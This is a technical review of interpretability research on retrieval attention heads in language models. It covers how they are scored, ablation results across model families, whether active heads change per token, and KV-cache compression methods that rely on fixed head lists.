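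The correlation between model families was below 0.1. Wu and colleagues attribute this to different pretraining recipes, but the low correlation isn't enough evidence for that. Heads are numbered arbitrarily, so the correlation would probably be low even between two models that differ only in their random seed. It does mean that a list of Llama's retrieval heads is useless for finding Qwen's, but it doesn't show whether the two families retrieve in different ways.

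In the original paper, Wu and colleagues also reported that most retrieval heads work only some of the time. They measured how often each head copied at least one token of the needle. Twelve heads did so in every test in the long-context version of Llama 2 7B, and 36 did in Yi-6B-200K. Weaker heads copied only certain parts, such as the words about the sandwich or the park.

### What happens without these heads

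When Wu and colleagues ablated the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50 out of 100. Ablating 50 random heads did much less damage.

The errors changed as the researchers ablated more heads. At first the model recited only part of the needle, for instance mentioning the sandwich but not Dolores Park. With more heads ablated, it made up a fluent answer, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. Intact models sometimes failed too. When they made up an answer, their retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the prompt. When they quoted the wrong sentence, the heads were active but attended to that sentence.

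Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, repeated the ablation in newer models. In OLMo-2-7B, ablating 87 retrieval heads reduced accuracy on a needle test from 100% to zero, while ablating 87 random heads had no effect. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same contrast. Bayram also found retrieval heads in Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Across the four models, retrieval heads made up 4–9% of all heads.

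Reciting a hidden sentence is an artificial task, so Wu and colleagues also tried more realistic ones, but only on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. In the first, the model answered questions about recent news articles. GPT-4 had written the questions from one paragraph of each article. Ablating retrieval heads lowered the F1 score, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer, by as much as 23.1%, while ablating random heads made no significant difference.

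The second set of tasks covered general knowledge, questions that need several facts, and school mathematics. Losing its retrieval heads hardly affected the model's accuracy when it had to answer at once, but accuracy dropped a lot when it wrote out its reasoning first (chain-of-thought). In that reasoning, the model often overlooked facts in the question. A plausible explanation is that every step of written reasoning has to refer back to the question or to earlier steps, while an immediate answer can come from knowledge stored in the MLPs.

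### What "universal" means

Wu and colleagues call retrieval heads "universal", meaning that every model they tested that could recite a needle had some heads above the threshold. In Trott's terms, this is a functional match. It does not imply that different models use the same heads or have them in the same layers.

The claim is also weaker than it may sound. Only attention moves information between tokens, so a model that recites a needle must have heads that attend to it. The experiments add that these heads are few and that the model depends on them much more than on the same number of other heads. Neither result was inevitable, since retrieval might have been spread over hundreds of heads, or other heads might have compensated when these were removed, as they partly do in the self-repair experiments.

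Bayram's experiments suggest that the heads work similarly. The models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which represents a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers in its query and key. Some pairs rotate quickly and distinguish neighbouring positions, while others rotate so slowly that they change little over thousands of tokens. In one test, Bayram zeroed the 32 slowest of 128 dimensions in the retrieval heads, and recall fell from 100% to 18%. Zeroing 32 random dimensions left it at 98%.

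The effect went in the same direction in all five models that Bayram treated this way, which have 7 to 14 billion parameters and come from the OLMo, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. The size of the effect can't be compared across models, because the score identifies retrieval heads more accurately in some than in others. The finding comes from a single preprint by an independent researcher, but it goes further than most claims of universality because it concerns part of the mechanism and not just a score.

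### Heads that find a passage without copying it

Suppose a lease says "No animals may be kept on the premises", and someone asks whether a tenant can have a dog. The model may answer "no" without using any of the lease's other words, so a head that attends to the right clause would still get a retrieval score near zero.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, raised this objection and proposed a different score. They measure how much attention a head pays from the question to the relevant passage, before the model has written anything:

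$$\text{QRscore}_h(q) = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{t_q \in q}\ \sum_{t_d \in D^*} A_h^{t_q \to t_d}$$

Here q is the question, D* is the relevant text, and A is head h's attention from question token t_q to text token t_d. For a two-token question, a head that put 30% of its attention on the relevant text from one token and 50% from the other would score 0.4, the average of the two. The score includes all the attention to the relevant text, not just the highest weight, and the model doesn't have to repeat any of that text.

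They also chose heads using natural questions instead of the needle test. For Llama-3.1-8B, they used 70 questions about long chat histories from the LongMemEval benchmark. Of the 32 highest-scoring heads, only 8 were among the 32 highest by the older score. Ablating the new 32 made the model fail the needle test almost completely, while ablating the old 32 lowered its performance much less. The older score had therefore missed heads that mattered more for the needle test, even though it was based on that test.

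Bayram also found that the choice of score changes which heads count as retrieval heads. His main score measures whether a head's strongest attention lands anywhere in the needle when the model is about to answer, and a stricter one tracks attention while the model writes the answer. The top heads by these two scores overlapped by 47% in OLMo-2-7B and 22% in Qwen2.5-7B, so two papers using different scores can both report retrieval heads in the same model but describe mostly different heads.

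Zhang and colleagues then ranked passages by how much attention the heads gave them, and gave the model only the top-ranked ones. They tried this with Llama models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and on some tasks with Qwen2.5-7B. It improved the 8-billion-parameter Llama's results by more than 10% over reading the full text, both on the chat histories and on checking claims about whole books. On the books, the 70-billion-parameter model improved from 63.9 to as much as 76.7. The smallest model scored at most 24.4 on the books, against 25.2 with the full text, probably because finding the right chapters doesn't help much if the model cannot judge the claim. It did improve a great deal on the chat histories.

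Even this broader score leaves out some long-distance reading. In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. They found heads in the middle layers that follow the reasoning text step by step while the model writes its final answer. These heads hardly overlapped with the top ten retrieval heads by the copying score. Much of newer models' output is reasoning, so surveying only their retrieval heads may miss a large part of how they use a long context.

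### Retrieval from one language into another

Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, asked what happens when the needle and the answer are in different languages. They first ran the ordinary needle test in English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Afrikaans. In Qwen2.5-7B, 58% of the retrieval heads they found worked in all five languages, compared with 46% in Llama-3.1-8B and 42% in the 3-billion-parameter Phi-3.5.

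Then they gave the models an English text and asked for an answer in another language. When the model writes "Hund", a head gets credit if it attends most to "dog". To score heads for answers in English, they used Chinese texts. Another language model matched the words across languages, with moderate accuracy when the researchers checked it against a human. Patel and colleagues call the heads that score well retrieval-transition heads. For most languages, only 2 of the top 15 transition heads in Qwen2.5-7B were also among its top 15 ordinary retrieval heads. The transition heads were mainly in the middle layers, while many of the strongest ordinary retrieval heads were in the last few.

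Ablating 25 transition heads was much more harmful than ablating 25 retrieval heads. These are average accuracies on school mathematics problems in English, Chinese, German and Swahili, with question and answer in the same language:

| Heads ablated | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 | 24.7 |
| 25 random heads | 52.0 | 23.3 |
| 25 retrieval heads | 38.9 | 19.7 |
| 25 retrieval-transition heads | 6.7 | 7.7 |

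Patel and colleagues believe that transition heads turn language-independent concepts into words of the target language, but ablating them may have damaged something more general. In Llama, accuracy fell from 73.2 to 3.6 even on English problems, which require no translation. Among the German reasoning questions that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong under both ablations, its output was incoherent or repetitive in 64% of cases without its transition heads, compared with 13% without its retrieval heads. A model that can no longer write sensible German will fail a retrieval task even if it found the answer.

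Patel and colleagues also found both kinds of head in larger models. In Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, shared and language-specific retrieval heads occurred in similar proportions and positions to those in the 7B model. In the 42-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts version of Phi-3.5, shared retrieval heads outnumbered language-specific ones. Transition heads also appeared in Qwen2.5-32B and the larger Phi model. The researchers did not ablate heads in these larger models, so the evidence there is limited to attention.

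Their head counts are not comparable with the earlier ones, because they used a threshold of 0.01, while Wu and colleagues used 0.1. At the lower threshold, 203 of the 784 heads (26%) in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B count as retrieval heads in at least one of the five languages. Bayram counted 59 in the base model, using a threshold of 0.1 and his own score.

### Retrieval from images

Defining retrieval as copying doesn't work when the answer is in a photograph or a chart. In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore adapted the query-focused score to models that read both text and images. They applied it to six of these models from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 series, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the model and task, 4–10% of the heads accounted for half of the total score.

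Most of the ablations were on Qwen3-VL-8B. Removing the heads identified by the needle tests lowered its score on questions about long documents from 48.2 to 5.7, and on questions about slides from 71.2 to 8.9. Random ablations lowered the scores to 32.2 and 52.6. On visual reasoning tests, accuracy dropped by 24 points when the model answered immediately and by 39 when it reasoned first. This extends the 2024 chain-of-thought result to another model and another kind of input, although Li and colleagues caution that longer answers also give an ablation more chances to cause errors.

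The ablation did far more damage when it also covered the model's reading of the text and the question, so much of the retrieval seems to happen before the first word of the answer. The original score cannot detect this early retrieval, which supports Zhang and colleagues' decision to score attention from the question.

Li and colleagues also confirmed that later training leaves most of these heads in place. Of the 58 highest-scoring text-retrieval heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, 46 were already in the top group in Qwen3-8B, the text-only model. Input length changed the top group more. Averaged over the six models, 71% of the top heads for text at 128,000 tokens were also top heads at 8,000, compared with 60% for images. Still, ablating the heads found at either length ruined retrieval at the other, so the core of the set seems to stay the same.

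### A model without its retrieval heads as a bad example

Two groups have improved models by using copies with the retrieval heads ablated. If retrieval heads keep a model faithful to a text, a copy without them should make the mistakes that the intact model ought to avoid.

Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoRe*, applied this idea while a model writes. They found retrieval heads in Llama 3 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters with the needle test, ran each model with and without them, and combined the two predictions for every next token:

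$$p(x) \propto \exp\big[(1+\alpha)\log p_{\text{intact}}(x) - \alpha \log p_{\text{ablated}}(x)\big]$$

α sets how strongly the ablated copy's probability for a token lowers that token's score, and in one version it rises when the intact model's predictions are more uncertain. In an invented example, the intact model gives the right answer, which is in the text, a probability of 0.5 and a familiar wrong answer 0.4. The ablated copy gives them 0.2 and 0.7. With α = 1, the scores become 0.5²/0.2 = 1.25 and 0.4²/0.7 = 0.23, so the right answer's slight lead grows to more than five to one.

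One benchmark replaces the true answer in a passage with a different name and checks whether the model follows the passage. The method raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 60.6 to 66.1 and the 70-billion-parameter model's from 76.1 to 79.8. But using the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model as the bad example for the larger one lowered the score to 68.4. An older method, which contrasts the model's outputs with and without the passage and uses no information about heads, reached 84.7.

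Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, used the same contrast for training, in a method called RetMask. They had a model answer ordinary user questions with and without its retrieval heads. They then trained the intact model to prefer its own answers to those of the ablated copy, using direct preference optimization, a standard technique. They aimed to improve performance on long texts, but the training texts were short, with questions averaging about 64 tokens and answers about 495.

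The method worked best for Llama-3.1-8B. At 128,000 tokens, the model's average score on HELMET, a suite of long-context tasks, rose from 46.4 to 48.7, with the biggest improvements in citing sources and ranking passages. The retrieval scores of the targeted heads rose, while those of the other heads hardly changed.

The gains differed by model, and so did the part that retrieval heads played in them. As a control, Ma and Okazaki also trained models against a copy that lacked the same number of other heads. These are the changes at 64,000 tokens, the longest texts that all four models read:

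| Model | Trained against a copy without retrieval heads | Trained against a copy without other heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +1.50 | +0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.35 | +1.35 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +0.59 | −1.82 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | +0.47 | −0.73 |

For Qwen3, the choice of heads made a difference of 0.3 to 1.7 points at shorter lengths but almost none at 128,000 tokens, where a copy of the model with randomly chosen heads removed was slightly more useful than one with retrieval heads removed.

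Ma and Okazaki's explanation is that Llama's retrieval depends on a few heads, so removing them makes its answers clearly worse, while in the other models weaker heads make up for the loss. This is consistent with self-repair, and it would be useful to know in advance whether a new model depends on a few heads in this way. But the pattern is based on four models, and the scores for one of them, Olmo-3-7B-Think, are not comparable because it writes out its reasoning before it recites the needle. The Olmo results also changed when Ma and Okazaki corrected an error in their code, and the method appeared to help all the models only after that correction. They did not test the method on models above 8 billion parameters.

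### The largest models with known retrieval heads

Taken together, these studies report retrieval heads of one kind or another in the following models:

| Study | Models | How the study tested the heads |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Llama 2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, Yi 6B and 34B, Qwen1.5 14B | Ablation, on the needle test |
| Gema and colleagues | Llama 3 8B and 70B | Ablated copy as a contrast |
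| Zhang, Yin and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Qwen2.5 7B | Ablation in smaller models; ranking of passages at 70B |
| Bayram | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, OLMo 2 7B | Ablation in OLMo and Qwen |
| Patel and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, 14B and 32B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-3.5 3B and 42B | Ablation at 7B and 8B only |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 32B, Qwen3-VL 8B and 32B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B | Ablation, mainly in Qwen3-VL 8B |
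| Ma and Okazaki | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, Olmo 3 7B (two versions) | Ablated copy as a training signal |
| *Head Dimension Matters* | Models of 0.6B | Score only |

The largest models in which retrieval heads have been studied are the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, both from 2024. They are about twice the size of Yi-34B, but the evidence from them is less direct than an ablation on the needle test. The Llama 3 experiment shows that removing the retrieval heads changes the model's predictions in a way that makes them useful to steer away from, but it doesn't show how much of the model's retrieval depends on those heads.

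The evidence for Llama 3.1 comes from ranking passages, where Zhang, Yin and colleagues compared their chosen heads with a method that averages the attention of all heads. On the chat histories, the 32 chosen heads of the 70-billion-parameter model placed 88% of the relevant passages in the top ten, compared with 58% for all heads together. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 92% and 85%. So a few heads in the larger model clearly indicate where the answer is, and averaging them with the rest hides this more than in the smaller model.

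This makes the chosen heads good indicators, but it doesn't show that the model relies on them. On BEIR, a standard collection of search tasks, the 70-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher when the researchers asked it to rank the passages in batches (51.9) than when they derived the ranking from its heads (50.1). With the 8-billion-parameter model, using the heads scored higher, 49.7 to 46.3.

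## Whether the same heads do the retrieving at every token

A list of retrieval heads based on average scores does not show whether the same heads retrieve at every token. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* that which heads retrieve changes from token to token. They call the heads that retrieve at a given token dynamic retrieval heads and those on the fixed list static retrieval heads, and they argue that the static heads cannot replace the dynamic ones.

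The active retrieval heads change at almost every token, but the published numbers suggest that nearly all of them come from one fixed group of about 100. Without such a group, a list of retrieval heads would be a poor guide even to the next token in the same model, and there would be little point in looking for a similar list in a frontier model.

### A score for each generated token

Lin and colleagues ran the needle-in-a-haystack test on five open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Newer models may have seen the usual needles in training, so the researchers hid a "magic word" that was a random string of letters and digits, and asked the model for it.

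The model generates one token per step. A head is active at a step, and scores 1, if it copies that step's token under the definition used for the original retrieval score. Otherwise it scores 0.

To compare two sets of heads, Lin and colleagues use the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If heads 1 to 4 are active at some step and the static list consists of heads 3 to 8, the two sets share two heads out of eight distinct heads in total, so the overlap is 2/8 = 0.25. The overlap ranges from 0 for sets with no heads in common to 1 for identical sets.

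| Model | Heads active at an average step | Heads active at some step | Overlap with the static top 20 | Overlap between one step and the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0 | 238 of 1,024 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.7 | 149 of 672 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 8B | 20.2 | 415 of 1,152 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.2 | 172 of 1,600 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.1 | 176 of 768 | 0.18 | 0.51 |

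In Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 heads were active at an average step, but 238 were active at least once. The overlap between consecutive steps was 0.28, so if 13 heads are active at each step, only five or six are active at both.

### A pool of about 100 heads

The choice of 20 heads for the static list is arbitrary, so Lin and colleagues also tried lists of 50 and 100. The overlap fell in every model. In Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 0.3512 with 20 heads to 0.2106 with 50 and 0.1236 with 100. They conclude that the active heads are not just rotating within a slightly larger fixed pool, and that even the longer lists leave most of them out.

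However, the Jaccard overlap has to fall when one set becomes much larger than the other. If the static list in the example above grew to 40 heads, including all four active ones, the overlap would still fall to 4/40 = 0.10.

The published averages allow a more direct check. The static list has 100 heads, so the list and the heads active at any step together contain at least 100 heads. An average overlap of 0.1236 therefore means that, on average, at least 12.36 of the heads active at each step are on the list. An average of 12.97 heads are active per step, so the list covers at least 95% of them. Even if the list covered every active head at every step, the average overlap would be only about 0.13.

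The shares below are own arithmetic from the averages that Lin and colleagues published, not results they report. They are minimum values, rounded down.

| Model | Active heads in the static top 20 | In the top 50 | In the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 81% | 95% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64% | 90% | 99% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45% | 74% | 89% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67% | 90% | 98% |
| Phi-4-mini | 60% | 88% | 98% |

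A longer list includes a larger share of the active heads, even though the Jaccard overlap falls. A fixed pool of roughly 100 heads, which is 6% to 15% of the total in these models, therefore accounts for most of the retrieving. Lin and colleagues are right that a list of 20 is too short, because it may miss nearly half the active heads in Llama 3.1 8B. But the 138 or more heads outside the top 100 that were active at some step together account for at most 0.6 active heads at an average step.

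The calculation assumes that the overlap and the number of active heads are averaged over the same steps. That seems likely, because the appendix with the longer lists gives the same overlaps for the top 20 as the main table, but Lin and colleagues don't say which steps they used. If no head was active at 10% of the steps, and they left these steps out of the overlap but not the count, the minimum for Llama 3.1 8B would drop from 95% to about 86%.

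Lin and colleagues also report the entropy, a measure of how evenly the retrieving is spread across heads, and one of their values is hard to reconcile with the calculation. In Llama 3.1 8B the entropy is 3.8, about what 45 equally active heads would give, which is compatible with a pool of 100. In Llama 2 13B it is 4.9, equivalent to about 134 equally active heads, which is too many if 100 heads do 98% of the retrieving. Either the two figures cover different steps, or Lin and colleagues applied the entropy formula to probabilities that do not add up to one. Anyone with their data for each step could settle this by counting how often the active heads are on the list.

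### Ablating the heads that are active at each step

Lin and colleagues also claim that the dynamic heads are irreplaceable. To test this, they ran each step once, noted which heads were active, threw away the token, and ran the step again with those heads ablated. In other runs, they ablated the same number of heads on average, taken either from the top of the static list or at random. Ablating the active heads made Llama 3.1 8B fail at nearly every text length and needle position. With static or random heads ablated, it failed only at some of them.

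The comparison is lopsided because Lin and colleagues pick the active heads by looking at the token the model has just produced. A head counts as active only if it attends most to a copy of that token, so the ablation removes every head that does so at that step. Ablating a fixed list of 13 heads removes some that are idle at that step and leaves other active heads running, so it would do less damage even if all the retrieving came from a pool of 20 heads. Ablating the entire top 100 heads, or choosing the heads before the token is known, would be more informative.

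The ablation also removes all the active heads together, and by the calculation above, about 95% of the active heads in Llama 3.1 8B belong to the pool. It therefore cannot show that the rarely active heads outside the pool matter. Testing that would require ablating only those heads and checking whether the model still finds the needle.

In a second experiment on the same model, Lin and colleagues ablated increasing numbers of active heads, using texts of 5,000 tokens. Accuracy fell from 100% to zero by the time they had ablated 20 heads. They count an answer as wrong if any character of the magic word is wrong, so an error at a single step fails the test.

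Once at least five active heads were ablated, between 4.5 and 7 previously idle heads from the static top 20 became active, counting the step with the most such heads in each test. Lin and colleagues stress that this was not enough to preserve the correct answer. The effect resembles the partial self-repair found with other kinds of head. It also shows that heads on the static list can start retrieving when others stop, as one would expect if they belong to a common pool.

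### Reading the active heads from the model's state

Lin and colleagues trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict from a model's last-layer activity which heads are active. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe found 84% of the active heads, and 83% of the heads it identified were active. The other models gave similar results.

The probe does not show that the model plans its retrieval, although they describe the result as evidence that it does. The probe reads the last layer at the same step, after all the heads have run. The last layer also largely determines the next token, and whether a head counts as active depends on that token.

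The better evidence for planning comes from finding the combinations of last-layer activity and head scores that correlate most strongly. The best correlation was 0.97 with scores at the same step, 0.93 one step later, and 0.92 two steps later. So the model's state contains information about upcoming retrieval. But the test has the model recite a string in order, so this information may be little more than the model's current position in the string.

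### Questions that need several facts

The needle test only requires copying, so Lin and colleagues repeated their experiments on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from different passages. Here they scored each head by how much of its attention went to the supporting facts:

$$S_{h,t} = \frac{\text{attention to the supporting facts}}{\text{attention to the context, without its first and most recent tokens}}$$

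The score excludes the first tokens because many heads attend to them regardless of their content. It also excludes recent tokens. If a head puts 60% of its attention on the first tokens, 20% on recent ones, 15% on the supporting facts and 5% on the rest of the text, it scores 0.15/(0.15 + 0.05) = 0.75.

Ablating the heads with the highest scores at each step again hurt performance much more than ablating static or random heads. This answers part of the objection to the needle experiment, because the new score does not depend on the token the model has produced. But the score still selects heads by their activity at that step, and it uses the known location of the facts.

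In a more practical test, Lin and colleagues hid the passages from the model while it wrote its answer. When an existing method flagged the draft as unreliable, five attention heads determined which parts of the text to show, and the model rewrote the sentence. In the dynamic version, the probe named five heads for each occasion, while the static version always used the same five. These are the F1 scores, out of 100:

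| Model | Dynamic heads | Static heads | Fixed random heads | No passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | 51.0 | 37.6 | 32.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.9 | 53.9 | 30.5 | 24.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 35.8 | 34.3 | 28.0 | 29.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 38.4 | 37.9 | 37.5 | 27.5 |
| Phi-4-mini | 26.9 | 25.1 | 11.1 | 23.3 |

Dynamic selection did best in four of the five models, but by a large margin only in Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama 2 13B, even random heads came within a point of the best result, so we can conclude little about that model from the test. Llama 3.2 3B did better with the fixed list. Lin and colleagues suggest this is because the model has so few heads that each must serve several functions, but Phi-4-mini has only slightly more heads and still did better with dynamic selection.

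The lead in Llama 3.1 8B also depended on using exactly five heads. With ten, the dynamic version scored 38.8 and the static one 37.7, while heads chosen at random each time scored 38.1. With 20 heads, the gap was 1.6 points. Lin and colleagues attribute the overall drop to extra heads adding noise when a step needs only a few. Yet about 13 heads were active at an average step in the needle test, so it isn't clear why ten would be too many. Without a convincing explanation for the 17-point drop, the large lead with five heads is hard to rely on.

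### Stable averages in two larger models

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Full Attention Strikes Back*, came to nearly the opposite view of retrieval heads. They studied two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, one specialised in coding and one in reasoning. They placed the same passage at the beginning and end of a long document and measured how much attention each head paid from the later copy to the earlier one. They used the same formula as the query-focused score of Zhang, Yin and colleagues, with the later copy in place of the question and the earlier copy in place of the relevant text.

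Zhou and colleagues report that a head's score hardly changes from one document to another, and that a single long text is enough to find the retrieval heads. They don't quantify this stability, so it is unclear how much the ranking varies.

Each head's average activity can be stable even if the set of active heads changes at every step. If a model has 26 retrieval heads and each is active at a random half of the steps, then across two consecutive steps an average of 6.5 heads are active both times and 19.5 are active at least once, so the overlap is about 0.33 (6.5/19.5). Yet each head's average over a long document is close to 0.5, and it would be about the same in a second long document.

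These invented numbers are close to the 13 active heads and the overlap of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B, so frequent changes in which heads are active are not evidence against a fixed pool. The real heads differ more in how often they are active, and their activity is probably not random. For example, Wu and colleagues had already noticed that some weaker retrieval heads copied only certain parts of the needle.

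The two scores also respond differently to small changes. Suppose a head puts 41% of its attention on the right token and 40% on another, and at the next step these figures are reversed. The head's per-token score drops from 1 to 0, while a score that adds up attention barely changes. Some of the changes Lin and colleagues observed may be of this kind, but nobody has measured how many.

Zhou and colleagues also found a lot of variation, but in how much of the text a given head attends to. In texts of 64,000 tokens, 21 tokens received 90% of one retrieval head's attention, while another head spread the same share over 24,621. The number also depended on the query. A head might focus on a couple of tokens for a needle question but spread its attention over thousands of related tokens for a broader topic.

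### Saving memory with a fixed list of heads

The question matters for how much memory a model needs to run. While generating text, a model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. This store, the KV cache, grows with the text. Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024) calculate in *DuoAttention* that a million tokens take up at least 137 gigabytes for Llama 3 8B, more than an 80-gigabyte GPU can hold.

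Several methods shrink the cache by discarding distant tokens for some heads but not others, using a fixed list or fixed set of scores to choose the heads. A restricted head can't attend to a discarded token, even if that token later becomes relevant. The performance of these methods is therefore a practical test of whether a fixed list is good enough.

DuoAttention keeps the full context for the heads on its list. All other heads can see only the first and most recent tokens. To make the list, Xiao and colleagues gave each head a gate α between 0 and 1 that mixes its normal output with its restricted output:

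$$\text{output} = \alpha \cdot \text{full attention} + (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{restricted attention}$$

They hid ten random 32-word passages in long texts and trained only the gates while the model recalled the passages. The training pushed every gate towards zero but penalised changes in the model's last-layer activity, so a gate stayed high only if restricting its head changed that activity. In Mistral 7B, choosing heads by their gates worked much better than choosing them by their attention patterns.

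Fu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Heads Matter*, developed a method called HeadKV, which does not keep the full context for any head. Instead, each head h gets its own budget of tokens:

$$b_h = \left(b - \frac{b}{\beta}\right) + S_h \cdot \frac{b}{\beta} \cdot L \cdot H$$

b is the average budget, L the number of layers, H the number of heads per layer, and S_h the head's share of the total importance score. β determines how much of the budget goes into a common pot. If b = 128, β = 2 and there are 1,024 heads, each head contributes 64 tokens to the pot, which makes 65,536. A head with 0.5% of the total score gets 64 + 328 = 392 tokens, and a head with a score of zero keeps 64.

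The scores come from a needle test in which the model must work out which of two candidate answers is correct. Before the model starts answering, the method selects the tokens to keep for each head, based on the attention from the last eight tokens of the prompt.

Zhou and colleagues used their stable scores for a similar purpose. Their method, RTPurbo, gives 210 of the 1,536 heads in Qwen3-30B-A3B access to the full context and restricts the others to the first four and the latest 8,192 tokens. At every step of generation, RTPurbo selects the tokens likely to receive 90% of the 210 heads' attention, and those heads attend only to the selected tokens.

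| Method | Models | Saving | Accuracy compared with the full cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuoAttention | Llama 2 7B (25% of heads keep the full context) and Llama 3 8B (50%) | Up to 2.55 and 1.67 times less memory | Similar on the needle test and most tasks in LongBench, a suite of long-text tasks |
| HeadKV | Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B | About 98.5% of the cache | 32.0 instead of 32.9 and 31.4 instead of 33.0, on LongBench questions |
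| RTPurbo | Qwen3-30B-A3B, coding and reasoning versions | At a million tokens, attention up to 9.4 times faster when reading the prompt and twice as fast when writing | 85.5 instead of 86.2 on RULER, a set of retrieval tasks, at 64,000 tokens |

If models often needed heads outside the list, the losses should be much larger. The small losses fit the calculation that a limited pool does most of the retrieving, but each method also makes up for gaps in the list. DuoAttention's list includes a quarter or half of the heads, far more than the pool. HeadKV leaves every head with some tokens. RTPurbo retrains the model for about 600 steps, during which the model may learn to work without the heads that lost access to distant text.

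RazorAttention, an older method, is a better test of a fixed list on its own because it involves no retraining. Zhou and colleagues ran it on the coding model with the same share of heads. It averaged 85.1 on the RULER tasks at 64,000 tokens, compared with 86.2 for the full cache. But on MuSiQue, a set of questions that need several facts, it scored 29.2, compared with 38.3 for the full cache. RTPurbo scored 35.3, so the retraining recovered part of the loss. Heads outside the list may well matter more for such questions than for simple retrieval, which would support Lin and colleagues' concern about rarely active heads.

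The number of heads on the list also affects accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues let only 10% of heads keep the full context instead of 15%, accuracy on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 88.2 to 79.3. Raising the share to 30% brought no improvement. The questions are short, but the model's written reasoning averages around 10,000 tokens, so heads with a window of 8,192 tokens can lose access to the question before the model answers.

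A list of heads made with a needle test may also be wrong for this kind of model. *Which Heads Matter for Reasoning?* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to find the heads a model needs for written reasoning, and reports that they are distinct from retrieval heads. Keeping the full context only for those heads saved 20–60% of the cache with almost no loss of accuracy. The result suggests that different tasks need different lists, but because this list is also fixed, it does not show that the heads must change at every token.

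Lin and colleagues propose predicting which heads will be active and loading the full context only for those. Their probe would need to predict the heads before the step begins, and they have not built such a system.

### A fixed list that selects new tokens at each step

*DYSCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one fixed list of heads for every task but changes the selection of tokens at every step. The method is meant to make models more accurate on long texts, not to save memory. The list comes from the query-focused method of Zhang, Yin and colleagues, who found the heads using questions from the Natural Questions dataset.

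Before generating each token, DySCO runs the model only as far as the middle layers, averages the attention of the listed heads, and blends in the averages from earlier steps. It selects the tokens with the most attention until they cover 95% or 97.5% of the total attention, up to a limit of 8,192 tokens. Then it runs the whole model and adds log β to the attention scores of these tokens in every head, which multiplies their weight by β before the softmax divides by the total. With β = 3, for example, a passage that would have received 10% of a head's attention gets 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9) = 25%.

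Ye and colleagues got the idea from a task in which the model follows a path through a long list of connections. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B's accuracy at a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. In most steps, the listed heads still found the correct connection, ranking it among the top 5%, but the share of attention they gave it dropped sharply.

DySCO improved results on long texts in Llama-3.1-8B and in Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. On the path task at 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-32B went from 21% to 33%. Ye and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time in Qwen3-8B:

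| Version | LongBench v2 (64,000 tokens) | Path task (16,000 tokens) | Multiple-choice questions on long texts (128,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 43.4 | 19 | 61 |
| DySCO | 51.2 | 33 | 66 |
| Random heads instead of the list | 47.0 | 20 | 63 |
| Tokens selected once, at the start | 47.5 | 23 | 64 |

Both the list and the repeated selection contributed to the gains. A fixed list of heads can evidently still work when the information a model needs changes as it writes, as long as those heads can attend to different tokens. Averaging 16 heads also makes it less important which of them are active at a given step. Ye and colleagues did not compare their list with heads chosen anew for each token, so that approach might still do better.

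### Model sizes in these experiments

The largest model in any of these experiments is Llama 3 70B. Xiao and colleagues tested DuoAttention on it with half the cache, but only on short benchmarks. The model scored 47.1 on programming problems, compared with 47.9 with the full cache, and its score on general knowledge questions hardly changed. With an older method that keeps only the first and most recent tokens in every head, it scored 5.6 on the same problems, so the choice of heads matters in this model. These benchmarks are too short to show whether the list of heads would work over tens of thousands of tokens.

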